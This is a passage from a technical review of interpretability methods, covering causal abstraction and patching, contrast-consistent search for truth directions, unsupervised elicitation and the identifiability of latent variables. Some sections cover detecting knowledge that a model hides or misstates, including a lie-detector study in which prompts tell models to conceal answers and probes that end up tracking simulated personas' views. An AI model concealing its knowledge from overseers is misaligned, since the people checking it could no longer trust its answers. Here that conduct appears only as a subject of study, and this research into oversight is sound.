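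This makes the difference of means safer against exaggeration, but it still uses class labels. In contrast, CDAS can do without a label for the correct answer and still produce an excess. The amount of supervision and the risk of exaggeration are separate questions:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Effect compared with the whole state |
|---|---|---|
| DAS with cross-entropy | The source's correct answer | Usually larger |
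| DAS with squared error aimed at *G* | The site's measured effect on two chosen answers | Close |
| CDAS | The model's own output on the source input | Close at the last state, often larger inside |
| Difference of means | A class label for each state | Close |
| PCA on pooled states | States alone | Usually smaller |

According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues call the training signal in CDAS "a weaker but more faithful supervision signal". It is weaker because the model provides the target distribution, so the loss can be computed without anyone specifying the correct word. CDAS still requires pairs of base and source inputs, which determine what it learns to transfer, just as contrast pairs determine what PCA finds.

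The target is also the model's output for the entire source input, not for the patched site alone. This explains why CDAS did well at the last state but not inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz counted 4,630 sites where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, with or without another region. CDAS produced an effect significantly above that of the whole state at 3,720 of them, cross-entropy at 4,300, and the squared error aimed at *T* at 4,354. Matching the model's own distribution did not prevent these effects, although they were small for CDAS, with a median of 0.02 *T* across all these sites.

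The training objective can also score the model's internal states as well as its outputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* adds a contrastive loss to the usual loss on behaviour, and in some runs switches the behavioural loss off. For the contrastive loss, it selects the best map by earth mover's distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are, instead of by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This reduces the role of the output in choosing the map. But contrastive losses generally pull some states together and push others apart, so something still has to determine which states belong together.

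### PLOT

A search that doesn't use gradients can still depend on the high-level causal model. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) matches its variables to parts of a network by comparing how the output changes when each one is changed. The candidate parts, or sites, may be single neurons, groups of neurons, PCA directions or entire layers.

PLOT first records a "signature" for each variable and each site. A variable's signature is the change in the high-level model's output when the researcher swaps in the variable's value from a source input. A site's signature is the change in the network's output when the researcher swaps in the site's state from a source input.

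The hand-written network for hierarchical equality provides a small example. The base input is (0, 0, 1, 1), for which the answer is true, and there are two source inputs. In the table, −1 means the swap changes the answer from true to false, and 0 means no change.

| What is swapped | From (1, 0, 1, 1) | From (1, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *L* in the high-level model | −1 | 0 |
| *R* in the high-level model | 0 | −1 |
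| First object in the rival model | −1 | −1 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the network | −1 | 0 |
| *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the network | 0 | −1 |

*L* has the same signature as *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *R* has the same signature as *h*₃ and *h*₄. The first object's signature is equally far from both groups of neurons. The network's rows are the same under either hypothesis, but the researcher's model determines what they have to match.

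With many variables and sites, PLOT matches them using optimal transport, a mathematical method that here divides each variable's weight among one or more sites so that the weighted total of the squared distances between their signatures is as small as possible. The hypothesis enters again when the researchers decide how many sites to use and how strongly to change them, because they choose the settings with the highest IIA on a separate calibration set. They then measure IIA on a third set of pairs.

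Chang and colleagues avoid training a rotation, which leaves much less freedom to construct a match. But they still have to specify the variables and their counterfactual outputs. Optimal transport also assigns every hypothesised variable to some site, even if the network has no such variable. One version of PLOT lets irrelevant sites go unmatched, but it still requires a match for every variable. A match is therefore no evidence that the variable exists, so the test has to be IIA on the held-out pairs.

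The main practical gain is speed. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, PLOT's interventions on PCA directions came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS. Using PLOT to choose where to run DAS gave accuracy close to that of a full DAS search in about a twentieth of the time. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA supports the match between the network and the high-level model only for the pairs they evaluated, and doesn't prove that the network carries out that model exactly.

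### Dormant pathways

The most disputed kind of excess arises where the network appears not to use the patched site at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a subspace can create a variable instead of finding one. This happens by the same mechanism as in the "dog" and "give" example and the two-dimensional example with gradient (0, 1). They call a direction *disconnected* if its value differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, and *dormant* if its value could affect the output but is the same for both inputs.

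Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs of directions to be common in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. An MLP computes many hidden numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce a shorter vector. Many changes to the hidden numbers don't affect that vector, so there are many disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, for a variable that records which name comes first. Changing an MLP layer's activations along a DAS direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the entire MLP state increased it by 8%. The layer as a whole was evidently not passing on the information that the direction seemed to carry. They suggest that the same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights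 that do not appear to store it.

They don't reject DAS altogether. They found a direction for the same variable in the residual stream, used further experiments to trace how the model computes and uses it, and concluded that this direction was largely faithful to the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the MLP effects illusions and regard them as discoveries about how the network could respond. Their main technical argument concerns a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper that copies a number *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The natural explanation is that the third number carries *x* to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant.

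With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source, patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. To tell such directions apart, Makelov and colleagues compare the effect of the whole direction with that of only the part that can influence the output. If the part has a much smaller effect, they suspect an illusion.

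Wu and colleagues show that the obvious explanation fails this test. Only part of the direction (0, 0, 1) lies along (0, 2, 1), the combination that determines the output, and patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation for the suspect direction gives 2.6, so the genuine direction would do worse on the test than the supposed illusion.

However, this result depends on how one scales the remaining part. Wu and colleagues say that the original implementation rescales it to length one and expect this to make the failure worse. In the toy network it does the opposite:

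| Direction | Full direction | Relevant part, original length | Relevant part, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, both the genuine direction and the suspect one pass. The toy example therefore supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the test cannot reliably distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't prove that the original test rejects good explanations.

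They also offer another view of the suspect direction. The network's output can be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, where the first two terms normally cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces only the first *x*, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the network has two copies of the variable, and the intervention stops the first two terms from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such hidden copies.

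Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP directions had an IIA of at most 4.2%, although the model was 91.6% accurate on the task. Wu and colleagues would treat such a low score as a failure to find the variable. Their objection to the strength of the example is fair, since the patch changed the model's preference but rarely changed its answer. But a researcher who looked only at the change in preference would still have considered 46.7% a sizeable effect.

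Much of the dispute is about what counts as a discovery. The MLP direction is a real finding about what the network could do when someone changes its state, but the effect of −8% for the entire MLP is evidence that the network doesn't use the variable at that site on ordinary inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise say that whole-state patching cannot settle which interpretation to choose, but it does measure how much of the effect the network produces by itself.

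### Exaggerated effects and wrong variables

An intervention on the right direction can still give the wrong effect size. In GPT-2's residual stream, copying only the component along the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, while copying the whole state reduced it by 123.6%. Although the component had a larger effect than the whole state, separate experiments support the claim that the direction represents the order of the names.

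The toy network shows that the reverse is also possible. Patching along the suspect direction gives 5, the same as copying the whole state, so a check for excess would find none even if Makelov and colleagues are right about the mechanism.

A more common problem for methods that use labels or pairs is choosing the wrong variable. In the earlier review example, the three numbers of a state stood for topic, tense and sentiment. Suppose every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. The difference of means is then (6, 0, 2), which points mostly towards topic. If the model's answer depends only on the sentiment number, copying a negative review's state into a positive one along this direction has the same effect as copying the whole state. The intervention doesn't exaggerate the effect, but a researcher who calls this the sentiment direction is mostly describing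 topic.

A pair that differs only in topic reveals the mistake. Its states differ by (6, 0, 0), so copying the whole state does not affect the answer. But copying along the supposed sentiment direction changes the third number by 1.8, almost as much as the change of 2 from a real difference in sentiment. A different training objective would not have revealed this, because topic and sentiment always changed together in the original pairs.

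Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this kind of confusion in CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the paired sentences often differ in noun as well as grammatical number, such as "senators" and "minister". They built new pairs that changed only the number, such as "senators" and "senator". Cross-entropy DAS still had a median effect of 1.20–2.14 *T*, about the same as before, so the change of noun did not cause the excess. But these pairs still cannot separate grammatical number from other features of the plural word, such as its final "s".

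## Can consistency replace labels in finding what a model knows?

Researchers can label every sentence for grammatical number and build new pairs when they suspect that number has been confused with another feature. Truth is harder, because researchers most want to know what a model represents as true when it may output something false, or when the people checking it don't know the answer. Labels written by those people would only train a probe to find what they believe. Consistency might replace these labels, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, whatever anyone believes.

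### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was the first prominent attempt to find truth in activations this way. Its method, CCS, takes the last-token states of the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question and subtracts each group's average. A linear probe then turns a state *h* into a probability, *p*(*h*) = σ(*θ*·*h* + *b*), where *θ* is a direction and *b* sets the threshold.

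Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to minimise the average, over all questions, of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, confidence, is zero when either probability is zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
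|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS needs both terms because a probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent and one that always outputs 0 is perfectly confident, as the first two rows show. To answer a new question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.85 for the third row.

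The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so training does not determine whether a high score means "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one, so the test labels determined which reading they used. This barely inflates the scores. On 400 test questions, it would raise the average accuracy of pure guessing from 50% to about 52%. They also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, using statements joined by "and".

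CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose both answers equally often, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. The states therefore held a good deal of information about the answers that CCS did not find.

The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, attracted more interest. When Burns and colleagues began its prompts with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it was evidently not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

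### Zero loss for any yes/no feature

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the claim that truth has consistency properties that few other features share. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes/no feature of the question. If the feature assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the probe only has to output that value for the "Yes" version and one minus that value for the "No" version.

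The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions a city.

| Question | Truth: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Mentions a city: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The second probe's loss on the first question is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The probes give different answers about the cat, and the loss can't be used to tell which is right.

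A second theorem covers real probes, which never reach exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a truth probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the cat question. Subtracting both numbers from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The original confidence term differs between these pairs because it favors only probabilities near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it to favor those near 1 equally. The loss is then 0.02 for both pairs. Reversing the answers to selected questions can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier without changing the loss.

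Like the theorem about alignment maps, these results show that a misleading solution exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it. The limit to linear probes matters for CCS because the probe receives one state at a time. A direction that detected cities would give a high probability to both versions of the Paris question, which is inconsistent. A linear probe can use a feature to give consistent answers only if the network has a direction along which the feature's value reverses between the "Yes" and "No" versions. Experiments are needed to show how common such directions are.

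### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues looked for such directions by adding distracting features to ordinary prompts. In their main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. They also ran PCA on the differences within pairs.

| Prompts | CCS | PCA on differences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, unmodified | High accuracy on sentiment | High accuracy on sentiment |
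| "Banana" or "Shed" added at random | 50% on sentiment; many probes 100% on the added word | 50% on sentiment; high accuracy on the added word |
| Alice's opinion of the review added at random | Predicts Alice's opinion, not the sentiment | Predicts Alice's opinion, not the sentiment |
| Topic questions, with examples in which Alice refuses to say "company" | Almost half of the probes give Alice's answer for companies | High accuracy on companies |

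Normalisation may explain how a method built on contrasts can find the extra word in the second row, even though both members of a pair end with the same one. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the final state by (3, 1) when the next word is "Banana" and by (1, 3) when it is "Shed". Subtracting the group averages removes only the average shift, (2, 2). This leaves (1, −1) for every "Banana" pair and (−1, 1) for every "Shed" pair, which is the pattern that both CCS and PCA look for.

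The third experiment is more realistic, because a prompt might well mention someone's view. The researchers introduced Alice as an expert and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" regardless of the review's sentiment. All the unsupervised methods then tracked her view. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs.

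Alice's view is less explicit in the last experiment. The prompt shows her answering questions about the topics of three texts. She answers wrongly for the two about companies, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. In T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high for every topic.

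This weakens the UnifiedQA result. CCS remained accurate there despite a list of wrong answers, but in Chinchilla, a character with a reason to answer wrongly misled many of the probes. A probe trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, although Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its training data. The states apparently still contained the correct answer, but the unsupervised methods selected something else.

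### Prominence, prompts and pairs

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. This follows from the definition of PCA, which returns the direction with the most variation, but the cause is less obvious for CCS, whose loss has no term for variation.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traces it to the confidence term. Suppose two unit-length directions are both perfectly consistent, but the two members of each pair lie at 3 and −3 along the first direction and at 1 and −1 along the second. The smaller probability in each pair is σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 for the first direction and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 for the second, so their losses are about 0.002 and 0.07. CCS prefers the first direction only because the states are more spread out along it.

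In Llama-2-7B, on five datasets where CCS works well, the consistency term contributed less to accuracy than the confidence term. Training with only the confidence term, which favours prominent directions, still gave 81–100% accuracy. Training with only the consistency term, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth, gave 60–70%, and still only 58–77% when the training was changed to rule out the solution in which every probability is 0.5.

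The wording of the prompt can change which feature is prominent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. In Chinchilla, this made the unsupervised methods more accurate, especially PCA. In the other two models, the differences were less systematic. Without labels, a researcher could not have known which prompt worked better, and would have had no principled reason to choose one in advance.

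The choice of pairs also affects which property a method finds, as it did with PCA in the review example. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, the median CCS probe scored 55% at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem found that the two answers in a pair often differed in sentiment as well as plausibility. For "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, one answer is that the guests went hungry and the other is that they were gracious. The most contrastive direction tracked whether the answer was pleasant, while the second most contrastive predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

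### How much of the special structure survives

The theorem and the experiments show that consistency doesn't single out truth. They don't show that it is useless, although Farquhar and colleagues come close to that view. They cite a calculation by Emmons (2023) that PCA on pair differences was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, which suggests that most of CCS's effectiveness came from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency requirement.

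Schouten and Bloem's later results give consistency more credit. When they read the state at the full stop after the answer, the first principal component of the differences missed truth on three datasets, and CCS found it:

| Dataset | First component | Component that carries truth | Median CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
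| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

They also replaced the CCS loss with a ratio. For each direction, they added the two states of every pair and divided the variance of these sums by the variance of the states themselves. If the pairs lie at 3 and −3, or at 1 and −1, the sums are all zero and so is the ratio. The ratio therefore doesn't favor more prominent directions. One can find the direction with the lowest ratio exactly, without random starting points. This direction scored 87–100% on the five datasets where CCS works well, but 52% or less on COPA at either token.

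A consistency test can therefore rule out a feature that stays the same between the two versions, even a prominent one, but it can't distinguish between two features that both reverse, such as plausibility and sentiment in COPA, or the sentiment of a review and agreement with Alice.

A weaker defence is that, even if several features are consistent, there are few enough for a researcher to list them all and identify the model's own knowledge among them. The COPA result offers some support, since truth was second on the list, but recognising it required the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Stricter logical tests would probably exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a simulated person's opinions can be as logically consistent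 as the truth.

### Truth directions without a consistency loss

Later work often drops the loss and relies on the pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and takes the dominant direction of the differences between the model's states for them. If *d* is the difference for one pair, the calculation depends only on the sum of the matrices *dd*ᵀ. Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair turns *d* into −*d*, which leaves *dd*ᵀ unchanged. The method therefore needs only one bit of label information, to set the sign of the whole direction. Vicidomini acknowledges that writing the pairs still requires knowing which sentence is true.

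On 45 pairs of common facts, the direction found in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe trained on labels. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the AUCs were 0.638 and 0.841. A single direction appears to work best when the facts are familiar and similar.

Negation causes a more basic problem. A truth direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated sentences above true ones. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated sentences, the dominant direction had a cosine of 0.959 with a direction for polarity (whether the sentence contains "not") and only 0.157 with the general truth direction.

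The geometry can explain this even if every pair differs in truth. The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415, so they partly oppose each other. If they are equally long, 71% of the variation lies along their difference and 29% along their sum. The general truth direction is the sum, but the method finds the difference, which roughly tracks whether the sentence would be true without its "not".

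Researchers can also test whether a probe responds to the meaning of "not" or only to the presence of an extra word. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The replacement lowered the scores in models that had seemed to separate harmful from safe statements consistently, as it should if the probe depends on negation. Scores in other models did not drop.

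Another kind of contrast compares the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with the wrong ones. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrows the idea from a forensic test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method takes the difference between the state at the correct option and the mean state at the others, and averages these differences to get a direction. It then picks the option furthest along that direction. Because all the options belong to the same question, features of the question largely cancel.

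When prompts told eight models to hide what they knew, the method recovered the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70–0.87. On questions the models could not answer, it scored 0.28–0.40, where chance is 0.25. Adding the direction to one model's state at a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the direction has some causal effect.

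The labels are the model's own correct answers when it has no reason to hide them. Dingeto describes the method as needing no external collection of truths, but someone needs an answer key to know which answers are correct. Without labels, the first principal component of the options' states, centred within each question, gives a similar direction. This version again depends on how prominent the feature is, but only compared with other features that differ between the options.

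### From consistent probes to consistent labels

Another line of work applies consistency to a model's outputs. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a pretrained model to do a task well without giving it any correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduce internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that the model finds predictable as a whole. If *yᵢ* is the label for example *xᵢ*, the score is

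α Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "correct". The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

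This method matched fine-tuning on the correct labels on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. It did better than fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels at judging which response was more helpful and harmless. To show its limits, Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The rule is simple and consistent, but the method did no better than guessing, because the model did not already associate mentioning the sun with a better poem.

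The method's success thus depends on what the model already associates with the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which such methods work when the pretrained model's expectations closely approximate the process that generated the data. It calls the search unsupervised but the whole pipeline, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that unsupervised elicitation matched training on correct labels with 2,000 examples, but that correct labels improved performance more with about 30,000, probably because the model was then learning something new. They also expect unsupervised elicitation to fail where people consistently hold a mistaken belief and the model represents it prominently.

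### Stress tests in 2026

Most of these successes came from datasets in which truth was prominent, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on labelled examples of an easy task (here, comparing the sizes of numbers) and applies it to a harder one.

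The first challenge added distracting features to pairs of GSM8K solutions. Altering the tense of one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and adding punctuation changed it by less than 5. Adding a statement to the prompt that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

Naming the desired property in the prompt did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked whether political statements from the LIAR dataset were factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA directions matched the statements' political leaning, left-wing or right-wing, better than their correctness. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched the labels for toxicity at least about as well as the labels for sexual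 explicitness.

The second challenge was an imbalanced training set. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct GSM8K solutions than on a balanced set, as one would expect if the normalisation removes truth along with the final word. Unexpectedly, they did at least as well as on a balanced set when trained only on incorrect solutions.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation, which doesn't use that training set, exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 in the larger model but 0.67 in the smaller one. Performance was already low on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, attributes this to distractors such as length. Safe and malicious sequences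 had similar lengths, so a probe that follows length would tell them apart poorly.

The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the maths extreme scores and the opinions scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of total score variance that came from within the maths examples. If maths scores are 2 or −2 and all opinions score 0, the share is 100%. If opinions also score 2 or −2, it is 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. One prompting method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct, and CCS mainly separated maths from politics.

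Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined many unsupervised directions, hoping that at least one tracked truth, and they added the labelled easy task to the CCS loss, hoping that its labels would exclude the distractors. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. Cluster-Norm, an earlier method that normalises similar pairs separately to remove distracting features, did not appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was present.

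The researchers could detect these failures only because they had the correct answers for a test set. They also used those answers to fix the sign of each unsupervised probe, choosing the direction with the higher AUC. On tasks that people cannot check, researchers could not tell a probe that follows the professor from one that follows the truth.

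## What can be identified from activations alone?

A researcher without labels or pairs has only a collection of states. Many different sets of variables can fit those states equally well, so a better algorithm alone would not be enough to find the right one. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the example of a program that simulates a coin. It draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs "heads" if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses is enough to determine μ and σ separately.

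### Two Gaussian variables

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, *a* for how formal a text is and *b* for how positive it is. Across many texts, the two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

*p*(*a*, *b*) = (1/2π) exp(−(*a*² + *b*²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, which stays the same under rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

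*u* = (*a* − *b*)/√2, *v* = (*a* + *b*)/√2

The variables *u* and *v* also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. A researcher could describe the layer by *u* ("formal but negative") and *v* ("formal and positive") just as well as by formality and sentiment. The same is true of the pair obtained by rotating the axes by any other angle, and collecting more texts doesn't help the researcher choose between these descriptions.

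Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the problem by counting. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully described by its covariances. A state of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million of them, which is too few to determine the 16.8 million parameters of a linear map from 4,096 variables to that state. In the earlier review example, PCA could separate topic, tense and sentiment only because they had different variances and lay along perpendicular directions.

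### The impossibility theorem

Other distributions lack the Gaussian's symmetry, but that doesn't make the variables identifiable if the map from them to the data can be any smooth invertible function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this for disentanglement, learning a representation whose coordinates each track one underlying variable (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2019). For two or more independent continuous variables *z*, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, although every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z*.

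The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result so that all the coordinates mix.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only the third step mixes variables, and it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the last step restores the original distribution.

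For two uniform variables with the values (0.50, 0.84), the second step gives (0, 1). Rotating this by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). If only the first variable rises, from 0.50 to 0.84, both new coordinates change, to (0.50, 0.92).

Any data generated from *z* could equally have come from *f*(*z*), so a method that receives only the data cannot determine which variables produced it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs an inductive bias to select one solution, and that the solution will be right only if the bias suits the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true labels.

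### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

If the map is linear, other facts about the data can settle the question. The table applies the 45-degree rotation above to five kinds of data.

| Data | Original coordinates *a* and *b* | Rotated coordinates *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with equal variances | Independent | Independent |
| Each variable is 1 or −1, like a coin toss | Independent | Uncorrelated, but exactly one of them is always 0 |
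| Only one variable is active at a time | One is nonzero | Both are nonzero |
| Two environments; the variance of *a* is 1 in the first and 4 in the second | Uncorrelated in both | Correlation of 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second |
| Pairs of inputs that differ in one variable | One changes | Both change |

Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the difference in the second row. If the variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, an invertible linear mixture determines them almost completely. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists their order, scale, sign and starting point as the properties that remain undetermined. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables are, so ICA looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. This does not work for non-linear mixtures. *On the Identifiability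 of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that a function applied to each variable separately can give it any distribution, so the shape of the distribution carries no information.

Sparsity can refer to the activity of the variables, as in the third row, or to their connections. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that even Gaussian variables become identifiable if the pattern of which variables influence which measured numbers is varied enough. That assumption seems to suit a set of sensors better than the residual stream, whose individual axes have no special status.

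To use several environments, someone has to divide the data into groups in which the variables are distributed differently. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how such groups can make even non-linear mixtures identifiable, though in the simplest models the method recovers only the square of each variable, not its sign. Dividing texts into cheerful and gloomy ones would come close to labelling sentiment, whereas dividing them by source doesn't name a variable in advance.

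Pairs can also work when nobody chooses how they differ. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two nearby video frames of a robot arm, in which a few joints have moved and everything else is the same. The paper proves that knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones, is enough to learn a disentangled representation. The factors must be independent and continuous, and the set of unchanged factors must vary enough from pair to pair to isolate each one. Earlier guarantees in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) covered stronger supervision, such as labels for some factors or pairs matched on a known factor. With unannotated pairs, Locatello and colleagues reliably learned disentangled representations of images and could choose among their trained models without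 labels.

### Concepts in language models

Training a language model partly constrains its states. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers models that compute the probability of the next word from the product of a final state and a vector for that word. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their states and word vectors are varied enough, their final states differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map can still mix formality with sentiment. The guarantee also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, since models with nearly the same probabilities can have very different representations.

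*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to look for linear mixtures. It assumes that unobserved discrete concepts, such as tense or topic, generate the text. A model's states are then approximately linear mixtures of each concept's log probabilities given the text so far.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply the idea of unannotated pairs to text. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts out of five. Their method subtracts one state from the other and rebuilds the difference from as few concept changes as possible. They prove that accurate rebuilding alone recovers the changes only up to a linear mixture, and that sparsity then separates them, up to order and scale. The proof assumes that:

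- the model represents concepts linearly;
- the state has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts that change;
- the changes span all of these concepts and vary continuously;
- no two concepts always change together.

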